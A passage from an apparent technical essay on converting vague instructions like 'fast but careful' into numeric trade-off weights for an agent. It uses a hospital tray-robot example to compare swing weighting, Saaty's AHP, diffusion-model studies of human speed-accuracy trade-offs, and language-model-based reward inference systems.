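Monat developed the second idea as *global scaling*. The nurse names a time that would be excellent and one that would be terrible, and does the same for the risk. Suppose the answers are 30 and 300 seconds, and 0% and 10%. With equal weights, k is 270 / 0.1 = 2,700, and the robot chooses C. The basement route takes longer than 300 seconds, but it doesn't change the ends of the time scale, so k stays the same.

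To test this, Monat gave 42 students and staff a choice of three cars with nearly equal prices. The first was clearly the best apart from its price. The second had slightly better fuel economy and style than the third, and the same performance. When people used global scales and importance ratings, everyone's weights ranked the cars in the expected order. When they used swing weights and scales based on the three cars, 14% of them produced weights that put the third car above the second. The same happened to 23% of people in an experiment with televisions, while an experiment with guitars found little difference between the methods. The people whose swing weights gave the wrong order had put about a third of their total weight on price, which was too much for such a narrow price range. The others had put about a tenth on it. About two-thirds of the people in the car experiment preferred rating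 importance to comparing swings.

Monat designed these tests around the situation in which swing weighting is weakest, so they don't show that global scales are better in general. Von Nitzsch and Weber had found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, though Monat objects that they never asked people for the ends of that range. The proposal also assumes that when people rate importance, they are thinking of the same ranges they later name as excellent and terrible, which Monat presents as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

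The ends people name can also vary widely between people. In the car experiment, the price people considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If a second nurse kept the same time scale but considered a 2% risk terrible, k would be 270 / 0.02 = 13,500 with equal weights, and the robot would choose D. That may reflect a real difference between the nurses, or it may only show that one of them has no feeling for percentages. People who knew little about a product mostly told Monat that they had imagined the ends of their scales, whereas people who knew it well relied on experience. Most nurses have waited for a tray, but few will know what spill rate is normal.

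### Saaty's verbal scale

A nurse may prefer not to give numbers. The mathematician Thomas Saaty's *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, or AHP, lets people compare objectives two at a time in words and converts their answers into numbers. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) reproduces the scale from Saaty's 1980 book. The scale gives 3 for "weak" importance, which other versions call "moderate", and uses even numbers for judgements in between.

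The table treats each number as the ratio of the weight on care to the weight on speed and applies it to the scores above. The full method would also compare the routes in pairs.

| Care compared with speed | Number | k for A to E | Choice | k with the basement route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally important | 1 | 2,400 | C | 7,100 | D |
| moderately more important | 3 | 7,200 | D | 21,300 | E |
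| strongly | 5 | 12,000 | D | 35,500 | E |
| very strongly | 7 | 16,800 | E | 49,700 | E |
| extremely | 9 | 21,600 | E | 63,900 | E |

"Moderately more important" does not obviously mean three times as important. If it meant twice, k would be 4,800 and the robot would take C instead of D. Saaty defended the scale partly by showing that when people used it to compare things with known sizes, such as the areas of shapes, the resulting weights came close to the true proportions. But two areas have a correct ratio for the word to match, while care and speed have none until someone chooses the ranges.

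The numbers also have to multiply across comparisons, and the words don't obviously do that. Suppose the nurse is comparing three parts of carefulness and says that checking labels is moderately more important than moving slowly, which is moderately more important than being able to undo mistakes. If "moderately" means 3, then checking labels should be 3 × 3 = 9 times as important as being able to undo mistakes, or "extremely" more important. But the nurse could reasonably call that difference "moderate" too.

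AHP has a test for such conflicts. It measures how far a set of comparisons departs from perfect multiplication and divides that by the typical value for random answers. A result of 0.1 or less passes. The nurse's three comparisons score about 0.12 and fail. If the nurse changes the last one to "strongly", they score about 0.03 and pass, with weights of roughly 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Changing the word to fit the scale helps only if the scale is right. The test can't be used for speed against care, because a single comparison has nothing to conflict with.

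AHP also has the problem with ranges. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) compared it experimentally with direct ratios, swing weights and trade-off questions. The AHP group compared the options before the objectives, which one might expect to make them notice the ranges. Their weights were still significantly less sensitive to range than those from swing weighting or trade-off questions. The same was true of the direct ratios. Lin concludes that setting the weights separately from the scoring scales can make the final ranking arbitrary. This is a more serious objection for the robot than the choice of 3 over 2, because even a better number for "moderately" would produce a different k whenever the list of routes changed.

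### Language models that fill in the comparisons

Comparing every pair of objectives is slow, since ten objectives make 45 pairs. Several recent systems give the job to a language model. Han and colleagues had models carry out the whole procedure on legal questions, such as how distinctive a trademark is. Each model proposed criteria, compared them on Saaty's scale, worked out the weights and scored the possible answers. Pairs of law students did the same by hand to provide a standard for comparison. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the students' 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent, which left 60 questions. The table shows the percentage that each model answered correctly.

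| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with examples | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| AHP in one instruction | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AHP in three steps | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| AHP split among hand-designed agents | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| AHP split among automatically created agents | not tested | not tested | 65.0 | 81.7 |

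AHP improved on the ordinary prompt in only 2 of 14 comparisons, both with GPT-4o-mini, and the larger gain was about five questions. All four models are old and small by late 2026 standards, and current ones would probably follow the steps more reliably. When GPT-4o-mini worked in three steps, another language model judged its criteria closest to the students', but GPT-4o-mini answered fewer questions correctly that way than with the single instruction.

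These legal questions have reference answers, so a model can answer them correctly regardless of the weights it used. The tray question has no reference answer other than what the nurse wants. When a model writes "care is strongly more important than speed" on the nurse's behalf, it sets k at 12,000 for the five original routes, and only the nurse can say whether that value is right.

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a larger role. It has a language model draft the criteria and Saaty comparisons from customer reviews of products such as printers. Only 57.3% of the model's sets of comparisons passed the consistency test, so *CritLens* treats the draft as a starting point. Users can add criteria that the model missed and drag the weights up or down, while the program adjusts the underlying comparisons to keep them consistent. A procurement manager whom Wu and colleagues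 interviewed explained that no single set of weights would suit every department choosing among the same printers, because a design team needs accurate colour and a finance department needs fast double-sided printing.

Sliders like these let people see at once how changing a weight affects the ranking, but a percentage, like the word "important", doesn't set an exchange rate by itself. If the nurse moved the robot's slider for care from 50% to 60%, k would rise from 2,400 to 3,600 with the original five routes, and from about 7,100 to 10,700 with the basement route added. A slider marked in seconds per spill would mean the same thing with either set of routes.

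## How people carry out instructions to be fast and accurate

When people follow an instruction to be both fast and accurate, they act on an exchange rate between the two, even if they can't state it. Heitz (2014) notes in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that the vast majority of behavioural experiments ask for both, although more of one usually means less of the other. Ward Edwards objected that the instruction contradicts itself: "A computing machine would reject as insoluble a problem presented with such instructions."

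In 1963 Howell and Kreidler asked some groups to be fast, some to be accurate and some to be both, in what Heitz calls the first true experiment on the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed information test* (Lubczyk, Lukács and Ansorge, 2022), people asked to be both responded more like those asked to be accurate than like those asked to be fast.

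Naber and Murphy (2019) found something similar in *Pupillometric investigation into the speed‐accuracy trade‐off in a visuo‐motor aiming task*. They asked 17 students to move a cursor to the centre of a target as fast as possible, as accurately as possible, or with a balance between the two. A points system reinforced these instructions by making one pixel of accuracy worth as much as 5 milliseconds (ms) in the fast blocks, 10 ms in the balanced blocks and 20 ms in the accurate blocks. The exchange rate doubled at each step, so the balanced blocks were midway between the others. The students were clearly less accurate in the fast blocks, but their times and accuracy did not differ reliably between the balanced and accurate blocks. A group of 17 is too small to rule out a modest difference, and Naber and Murphy point to large variation between people, some of whom favoured accuracy.

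If people treat "fast but careful" the same way, the nurse's robot should lean towards care. The evidence for this is limited, though, and neither experiment used the word "but".

### A model of when to stop looking

Psychologists usually explain the trade-off with the *diffusion model*, which treats a choice between two answers as a noisy build-up of evidence. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Their evidence starts at 0 and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, the *drift*, while random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. They respond when the evidence reaches +a, which gives the correct answer, or −a, which gives the wrong one. The person largely controls the *boundary*, a. Lowering it makes answers faster but more often wrong, because the noise has less time to average out.

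In the simplest version of the model,

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The total response time also includes *non-decision time*, the time people spend taking in the dots and pressing a key.

When v and s are both 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from 11.9% to 1.8% and adds 1.17 seconds to the average decision. Each error avoided therefore takes about 11.5 extra seconds, calculated the same way as the robot's switch points.

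A boundary can take any value, so someone who chooses the best one reveals an exact k, in this case the seconds they would spend to avoid one error. If they minimise time + k × error rate, calculus gives

k = (s²/v²) × (sinh(2va/s²) + 2va/s²)

where sinh, the hyperbolic sine, soon grows almost exponentially. The table shows the results with v and s at 1.

| Boundary | Errors | Mean decision time | Implied k |
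|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 s | 2.2 s per error |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 s | 5.6 s per error |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 s | 13.0 s per error |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 s | 31.3 s per error |

You can't work out k from the error rate alone, because someone who rarely makes mistakes may be cautious or may just be good at the task. If the drift doubles because the task is easier, a boundary of 1 also gives 1.8% errors, but k is only 7.8 seconds. Dietrich, Huber and colleagues (2016) met this problem in *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, when they asked people which of two sets of dots was larger. People traded speed for accuracy, so their response times and error rates gave conflicting impressions of who had the better sense of number. Dietrich and colleagues then varied whether the instructions asked for speed, accuracy or both, and found that accuracy was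 the better guide to ability, especially when the instructions favoured it.

People could also speed up by guessing immediately on some trials and taking full care on the rest. Heitz describes an early model of this kind, which fitted some simple tasks. But on harder tasks, accuracy still rose with response time after researchers excluded the trials that looked like guesses. A user might care which strategy an agent uses even if the averages were the same. For example, few nurses would call a robot careful if it carried most trays very carefully and a few with no care at all, even if its overall spill rate were acceptable.

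### What the instructions change

Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, asked 32 people to judge the direction of moving dots as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurately as possible in others.

| Measure | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 650 ms | 832 ms |
| Correct answers | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Distance between boundaries | 1.29 | 1.63 |
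| Non-decision time | 306 ms | 349 ms |

The drift did not differ reliably between the two instructions. Under the accuracy instruction, people spent 182 ms more on each decision and made 2.6 fewer errors per hundred decisions, so they spent about 7 extra seconds for each error they avoided. Nobody had told them how much time avoiding an error was worth.

Non-decision time accounts for about 43 of the 182 ms. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* suggests that people trying to be accurate may check that they are about to press the right button. If so, being careful even in a task this simple involves at least waiting for more evidence and checking the action.

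*Reexamining the Effects of Speed-Accuracy Instructions with a Diffusion-Model-Based Analysis* (2023) fitted the model to four large experiments with more than a million responses, and let every part of the model vary with the instructions. The instructions mostly changed the boundary and, to a lesser extent, non-decision time. The effects on drift were small, and changes in how much the drift varied from trial to trial cancelled them out. In one experiment, however, extreme time pressure also lowered the drift. The suggested explanation is that people in a great hurry take in less of what they see, so they have worse evidence as well as less of it.

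Instructions can also change drift while people are learning a task. In Zhang and Rowe (2014), *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, six adults judged moving dots on six days. Each block began with "Be fast this time" or "Be accurate this time", and a points scheme supported the instruction. The accuracy instruction raised the boundary on all six days, but it raised drift only on the first day and clearly lengthened non-decision time only on the first three. The same instruction can therefore affect beginners and practised people differently.

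The result for the boundary holds across groups and wordings. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, Thomas, Scerif and colleagues (2026) tested 100 children aged 6 to 14, half of them autistic. The instructions changed the boundary and non-decision time, with no conclusive difference between the groups. Voss and colleagues, cited in *The diffusion model visualizer*, used wording closer to the nurse's. Asking people to "work especially carefully and to avoid mistakes" also raised the boundary.

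Changes in the boundary do not explain every effect of time pressure, though. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, collected 5,000 responses from each of 20 people under five levels of time pressure. A model in which time pressure changed only the boundary could not reproduce several patterns in the response times, such as whether errors were slower or faster than correct answers. Even a model in which every parameter could vary did not fit the data perfectly. The values of k in the earlier table are therefore a guide to how the trade-off works, but a designer should be wary of treating such figures as measurements of what a person wants.

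### One wording, different speeds

Rafiei and Rahnev named their five levels "extremely fast", "fast", "medium", "slow" and "extremely slow", and gave each a different time penalty. All 20 people had the same level names and penalties, and got feedback after every response. At the "extremely fast" level, 15 of them averaged 277 ms and did little better than chance, while the other five averaged 378 ms and were much more accurate. The 15 averaged 384 ms when told only to be "fast", about the same as the other five at "extremely fast".

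Zhang and Rowe's results for individuals show a milder version of this. All six people slowed down when the instruction stressed accuracy. Four clearly made fewer errors, but the other two improved so little that it could have been chance.

Heitz thinks different people are unlikely to choose similar boundaries in response to the same words. They may also drift back to their usual pace during a block of trials. Heitz adds that verbal instructions can produce only a few distinct levels of caution, and that getting more than three seems difficult. A robot that offered a nurse ten verbal grades of carefulness would probably offer more distinctions than people can use.

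### Points, deadlines and pace

To make instructions less ambiguous, the psychologist Paul Fitts scored people's answers with points. In the speed version, a correct answer within the time limit earned 1 point, a correct but late one lost 0.5, and a wrong but timely one lost 0.1. Compared with a correct answer on time, being late therefore lowered the score by 1.5 points and being wrong lowered it by 1.1. The accuracy version swapped the two penalties. People changed their speed and accuracy as intended, even without verbal instructions.

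Swensson and Edwards later removed the time limit. In their scheme, a correct answer earns D points, and r points are deducted for each second whether the answer is right or wrong. An error therefore forfeits as many points as D/r seconds of delay, so the scheme sets k at D/r. With 13 points for a correct answer and 1 point deducted per second, the best boundary in the earlier table is 1.5. Heitz considers this scheme better in principle than one with a time limit, but notes that researchers have seldom used it. People need time to learn what the points reward, whereas they respond to words at once. A program could use D/r directly, without that learning.

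The pace of a task can also imply an exchange rate between time and errors. For someone who wants as many correct answers per hour as possible, avoiding an error is worth the time it takes to earn a correct answer. In the model with v and s at 1, the best error rate is about 31% if each decision comes with one second of other time, such as a pause before the next trial, and about 10% if it comes with five seconds. Heitz reports that people become more careful when the pauses are longer, though some need around 20 trials to adjust and others never do.

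Deadlines affect people's decisions differently from verbal instructions. *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) reports three experiments that combined the two. Some blocks began with "Focus on being as speedy as possible" and others asked for as many accurate responses as possible. Each instruction appeared both with and without a deadline, usually of 1.35 seconds. Both the speed instruction and the deadline made people faster. According to the model fitted to the data, the instructions changed the height of the boundary, while a deadline made the boundary fall more steeply during the decision, so that people accepted weaker evidence the longer they took.

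The instruction "quickly" resembles a weighted sum, in which the robot accepts less checking throughout the trip in exchange for speed. "Be back in three minutes" resembles a limit, because the robot can start out carefully and drop checks only if time is running short. A robot that responds to both by raising its usual speed is less careful than it had time to be in the second case.

Instructions to be fast or accurate can also have little effect when a task has a strict time limit. Lubczyk and colleagues gave 235 students a test designed to reveal concealed knowledge, with a limit of one second per response and a warning after each mistake. One group was told to be accurate, another to be fast, and a third was told neither. Their average times on the most common items were 487, 470 and 479 ms, and neither speed nor errors differed reliably between the groups. When the experimenters asked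 90 of the students about their instructions afterwards, all of them could recall them, though nine needed the question clarified. The students had understood the instructions, but the time limit and warnings already required them to be both fast and accurate.

### Staying accurate when errors are cheap

Pay gives people a reason to adopt the experimenter's exchange rate between speed and accuracy, but many still don't. In *On the Difficulty of Overcoming One's Accuracy Bias* (2021), Hübner, Druey and colleagues asked 249 people to classify a letter 640 times each while ignoring the letters on either side of it. A correct answer after 150 ms earned 500 points, and the reward fell by one point per millisecond until it reached zero at 650 ms. Participants later exchanged their points for money. Four groups had different rules for errors.

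| What an error earned | Error rate | Mean time of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points less than a correct answer at the same speed | 9.5% | 443 ms |
| nothing | 11.4% | 431 ms |
| up to 250 points if fast, a loss if slow | 13.7% | 435 ms |
| up to 500 points if fast, a loss if slow | 18.6% | 412 ms |

In the first group, the penalty for an error was equal to that for 500 ms of delay. To estimate how much time accuracy takes, Hübner and colleagues drew a straight line through the results of the fourth group, where people differed most. The line ran from 50% correct at 190 ms, which is guessing, to 100% correct at 515 ms. Along this line, an average person needs an extra 325 ms to avoid half an error, or 650 ms per error. This is more than the 500 ms penalty, so the first group would have earned more by guessing as fast as possible. The same was true of the third and fourth groups,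 but not the second.

Few people guessed at top speed to earn more points. In the first three groups, hardly anyone fell below 75% correct. The most successful person in the third group earned 172,124 points with 91% correct, while an average person guessing at top speed would have earned about 200,000. Some people in the fourth group gave up accuracy, and the top earner there was right only 53% of the time, but many others in that group performed much like people in the first three. Describing the points as losses to avoid instead of gains made little difference.

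Hübner and colleagues call this an *accuracy bias* and suggest that it arises because errors feel unpleasant, rapid guessing can feel like cheating, and people associate accuracy with being careful and responsible. They conclude that participants prioritized their well-being over their pay. If so, "bias" may be too harsh a word, because giving up a little money to avoid feeling careless can be reasonable. One weakness of the estimate is that the line comes from comparing different people, and nobody checked that each participant could have moved along it.

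This matters for a robot that learns k by watching nurses carry trays. A nurse may walk slowly both to avoid a mess and to avoid the embarrassment of being seen spilling. The robot can't distinguish these motives from walking speed alone. If the nurse would not feel embarrassed by the robot's spills, copying the nurse's pace would make the robot slower than the nurse wants.

### What an agent can borrow from people

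In these experiments, people told to be accurate generally take longer and make fewer errors, unless the task leaves them no room to change. This gives an agent a reliable direction in which to adjust. A designer could test the robot by adding "carefully" to an order and checking that its choice moves down its table of routes or stays the same. A move from C to B would be the wrong response to the word.

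The experiments don't show how far the robot should move along the curve, because people given the same words settle at different points, even with explicit pay. Nor can a designer reuse the experiments' exchange rates between time and errors. Desender and colleagues' participants spent about 7 seconds per error avoided, whereas the robot's first switch, from A to B, takes 500 seconds per spill avoided. There is no reason to expect the two figures to match, because a spill, unlike a wrong key press in a laboratory, has to be cleaned up.

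The tasks are also very short. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, apply the diffusion model mainly to responses that usually take less than a second, and suspect that much longer decisions involve several attempts. Some evidence suggests that instructions have a similar effect in other tasks. In *Instructional Variations And Adults' Conceptual Tempo Performance*, students told to minimise time on a picture-matching test were faster and made more errors than those told to minimise errors. But a robot on a one-minute trip, or a coding agent on an hour-long job, can also look again, turn back or ask for help. None of these experiments measured how people divide their time among such options when told to be fast and careful.

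## Systems that turn verbal preferences into reward weights

Engineers have used four main methods to build agents that respond to phrases like "fast but careful". In some systems, a language model writes the reward weights as numbers. In others, a program infers which weights would have led someone to say the phrase. A language model can also write the whole reward function as code. The simplest method is to put the phrase in the agent's prompt and leave out the weights.

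### One policy for any weights

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the weights before training and the agent learns one way of behaving. If the nurse later cares more about spills, the designer has to train the robot again. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the objectives separate, so at each step the agent receives a list of rewards, perhaps one for time and one for spills. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy that results as

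π(a | s, w)

which is the probability of action a in situation s when the weights are w. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

To train such a policy, the designer draws new weights at random for each attempt, gives them to the agent along with its observations of its surroundings, and scores the attempt by the weighted sum of the rewards. Once the agent has learned what to do under each trade-off, the designer can change its behaviour just by giving it different weights. The tray robot doesn't need such a policy while it has only five routes, because it can calculate a score for each. It would need one if it had to choose its speed and path at every moment, because there would be too many possible trips to list.

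Language models can also take weights as an input. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that training for each preference separately would instead take one training run and one copy of the model per preference. *One Model for All* (2026) puts the user's numbers at the start of the prompt and trains the model to make its scores on the objectives match them. A 0.7 in that system is a target score, whereas in a weighted sum it helps determine how much of one objective to give up for more of another, so the same list of weights would mean something different in each kind of system.

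### The Bonn navigation system

A policy like this still needs a source for its weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot system, developed in and around Bonn, that uses language models to supply them.

The system runs three models in turn. The first uses images from the robot's camera to list the type of room, the lighting, the objects with their rough distances, and whether anyone is present. The second turns the user's words into written rules for particular surroundings, such as keeping further from people in a kitchen. It stores each rule with an explanation and can change or delete old rules, but its instructions treat reaching the goal and avoiding collisions as fixed. The third picks the rules that fit the current scene and outputs four weights between 0 and 1, for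 efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and velocity. A policy conditioned on these weights then drives the robot.

To test the last step, Sethuraman and colleagues ran the system on 27 indoor scenes and compared its weights with reference weights. The mean error was 0.10 with Mistral Large 2.1, 0.14 with GPT-4o, 0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.44 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaging the errors listed for the four weights gives slightly different figures, from 0.11 to 0.40, with the models in the same order. Gemini's weight on distance from people was off by 0.81 on average, while a program that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026.

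The researchers set the reference weights by hand, using 0 for minimal importance, 0.5 for medium and 1 for maximal. A low error therefore shows that the model's weights were close to the researchers' rough ratings of importance, but it doesn't show that 0.5 reflects the trade-off a user wanted.

The effect of a 0.1 error in the weights depends on what the correct weights are. With the tray robot's five routes scaled as before, if care and speed should have equal weight, shifting 0.1 from one to the other still leads the robot to choose C. If the correct weights are 0.8 for care and 0.2 for speed, k is 9,600 and the robot should take D. An error of 0.1 towards care changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, which raises k to 21,600, and the robot takes E.

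Sethuraman and colleagues also asked 24 people how a robot should move through four pictured rooms, then showed them what GPT-4o and Mistral produced from their answers. On a seven-point scale, people rated Mistral's rules 6.35 and its explanations 5.88, against 6.08 and 5.29 for GPT-4o. The two models' ratings did not differ significantly for the last step, in which they chose the relevant rules and explained the weights. But nobody ran those weights on a robot, so participants judged only the descriptions, and could have approved them whether the robot would pass half a metre or two metres away.

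Separate tests used a real robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each request. The times in the last column of the table are approximate because they are the average path length divided by the average speed.

| Place and request | Speed | Distance from people | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no request | 0.23 m/s | 1.01 m | 2.82 m | 12 s |
| Office, keep away from people | 0.17 m/s | 1.25 m | 2.66 m | 16 s |
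| Office, go slowly near people | 0.09 m/s | 1.07 m | 2.83 m | 31 s |
| Home, no request | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m | 14 s |
| Home, keep away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m | 43 s |
| Home, be efficient | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m | 33 s |
| Supermarket, no request | 0.20 m/s | 0.94 m | 2.31 m | 12 s |
| Supermarket, keep away from people | 0.12 m/s | 1.23 m | 3.28 m | 27 s |
| Supermarket, keep away from glass bottles | 0.19 m/s | nobody present | 2.59 m | 14 s |

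Every request changed the measure it targeted in the right direction, but it also changed other measures, sometimes by more. For instance, the robot's distance from the bottles rose from 0.94 to 1.06 metres when that was requested. The system measures efficiency by path length, and the request for efficiency shortened the path at home by 9%, but the robot slowed down so much that the trip took 33 seconds instead of 14. A nurse who had asked for an efficient trip would think the robot had misunderstood.

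Together, the three models took about 19 seconds, longer than any of the trips without a request. The robot can keep driving in the meantime because the policy runs separately, but it could finish a short trip before the new weights are ready. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that the system may change its behaviour unexpectedly if a model detects a person who isn't there or misses one who is. In a test on 70 photographs, the camera model they chose named the room correctly 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects, and a rule about bottles has no effect if the model misses them.

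### Weights from words and weights from comparisons

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, had earlier trained a single policy to search simulated houses for an object under any mixture of five objectives: time, path length, exploring the house, looking at objects, and safety. With equal weights, the policy found the object in 60% of trials and searched for 86 steps on average. When safety had four times the weight of each other objective, the policy's safety score rose, partly because it explored less of the house. It also stopped sooner, after 52 steps on average, and found the object in only 50% of trials. If asking a robot to be "careful" has this effect, the user may prefer to accept a few more bumps in exchange for a higher success rate.

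Hwang and colleagues compared three ways of finding a user's weights: a demonstration, a series of choices between examples of the robot's behaviour, and a written instruction that ChatGPT turned into weights. They measured how closely the results matched weights set by human experts, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of weights are in the same proportions. They also showed people two of the robot's trips and asked which better suited a scenario. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test.

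| Source of the weights | Similarity to expert weights | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 choices between single trips | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 choices between pairs of trips | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| One written instruction | 0.614 | 0.600 |

The instruction's score of 0.614 came from the best of four ways of prompting ChatGPT, and the worst scored 0.482. These scores are low. A program that ignored the instruction and weighted all five objectives equally would score 0.447 if an expert put all the weight on one objective, and 0.632 if the expert split it evenly between two. Yet people judged the trips based on instructions to be better than those based on a demonstration, whose weights were closer to the experts'.

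Cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour when one weight is much larger than the other. For the tray robot, weights of 0.6 on care and 0.4 on speed have a similarity of 0.94 to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first pair sets k at 3,600 and the second at 9,600, so the robot would take C with the first pair and D with the second.

### Working backwards from the words

Instead of asking a language model for weights, a program can ask how likely a person with each possible set of weights would be to say what the user said. This is the reasoning of the listener who infers a standard for "fast", applied to trade-offs. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, write it as

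p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

where θ is the weights, u is what the user said and M is the set of options on offer. The last term is what the program believed beforehand. The middle term describes the speaker, who may have two reasons for choosing the words:

p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

The first part covers words that pick out the option the speaker wants now, and the second covers words that describe what the speaker cares about in general. The number α sets the balance between them.

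Suppose only routes A and B are open and the nurse says "take the careful one". The phrase refers to B, which a nurse wants only if k is above 500. It also suggests that the nurse values care. In the table, the five ranges of k start out equally likely. A nurse who wants B calls it "the careful one" half the time. A nurse describing their priorities says it with a probability of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, from the lowest range of k to the highest. These figures are invented, and α is 0.5.

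| k, in seconds per spill | From the choice of route | From the description | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 500 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 500 to 1,500 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,500 to 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 to 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| over 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

This program keeps the last column to use on a day when all five routes are open, whereas a program that only follows instructions would take B and learn nothing it could use the next day. The column is still very spread out, which is appropriate because four words provide little evidence.

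Lin and colleagues tested the method on a flight-booking game. One player received secret weights on eight features, such as price and airline, and told a partner which of three flights to book. The players produced 2,568 messages. After reading a player's messages, the full model picked that player's best flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A version that used only the choice of flight reached 52.8%, and one that used only the description reached 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%.

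Even players who tried to describe everything they wanted left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. They mentioned the features they felt most strongly about, often the same ones in each round, while their choices kept giving new information about all eight features. Lin and colleagues suggest that choices may be even more useful in complicated settings, where people find it hard to state the exact point at which they would switch, which is what k represents for the nurse.

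People also choose their words according to how long the agent will be working alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish an *instruction*, which names an action, from a *description*, which says what something is worth. "Take route C" is an instruction, and "a spill costs us half an hour" is a description. If the listener will make H choices, Sumers and colleagues give an utterance the value

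(1/H) × its value for the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × its average value for future choices

When H is 1, only the present matters, so an instruction is best. As H grows, descriptions become the better choice because they still help when the options change.

In their experiment, 99 people advised tourists who were picking mushrooms, and 96 of them used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those going on to others. Sumers and colleagues then compared programs designed to learn each mushroom feature's value from this advice. A program that interpreted the advice literally earned 0.79 points per future choice. Two programs that assumed a fixed H earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred H together with the values earned 0.94. A program given the true H earned slightly less, 0.93, because people didn't follow the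 theory exactly.

If the same holds on a ward, the robot learns mostly about this trip from "take the careful one", and about every trip from "we can't have spills here". But the mushroom guides chose their advice from menus, and each description came with a number, such as −2 for blue, so they never had to rely on vague phrases like "quite bad". The flight game used free text, but it first gave players their preferences as numbers.

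### Language models as part of the calculation

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) recovered rewards from free-form remarks, partly by measuring whether each remark was positive or negative. Since then, language models have made the term p(u | θ, M) easier to estimate. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 70B to estimate how probable a piece of advice would be from someone who believed a given theory of how a game works. The model doesn't have to imitate a human speaker accurately, because only the differences between theories affect the result.

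Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine words with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel. A correction shows how far to go but not why. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may want to avoid the cone, change lanes or stay near a puddle. *QuickLAP* uses a language model to say which features the words concern, how far to shift each weight, and how confident it is. The new weight on a feature is then

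old weight + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

Here μ is the shift the language model proposes and ΔΦ is how much the correction changed that feature. The number σ² is small when the model is confident. When the words don't seem to concern the feature, Λ is large, and this keeps the feature's weight nearly fixed. If Λ is 1, μ is 1 and ΔΦ is 0.2, the weight rises by 0.84 when σ² is 0.25 but by only 0.36 when σ² is 4.

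In simulated driving, *QuickLAP* learned the simulated driver's weights much more accurately than a method that used only the corrections, with remarks ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". Dropping the correction from the formula made little difference in these tests, as long as the language model was still given the correction's effect. When the model was given only the words, its accuracy fell; "Be careful" is hard to interpret without knowing what the speaker has just seen.

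The correction mattered more for the 15 participants who were not experts. They said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't refer to any feature the system weights, and the full method had significantly less error than either words or corrections alone. Abi Nader and colleagues had shown each person the driving to teach, so they could measure error against it. A nurse who has never watched the ideal trip may correct the robot less consistently.

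### Reward functions written as code

Between 2023 and 2024, several groups had language models write the reward function itself. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), by Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model first described the requested movement in more detail, then wrote code that set the reward terms and their weights. A motion planner then worked out how the robot should move. This method completed about 90% of the test tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the model called ready-made skills.

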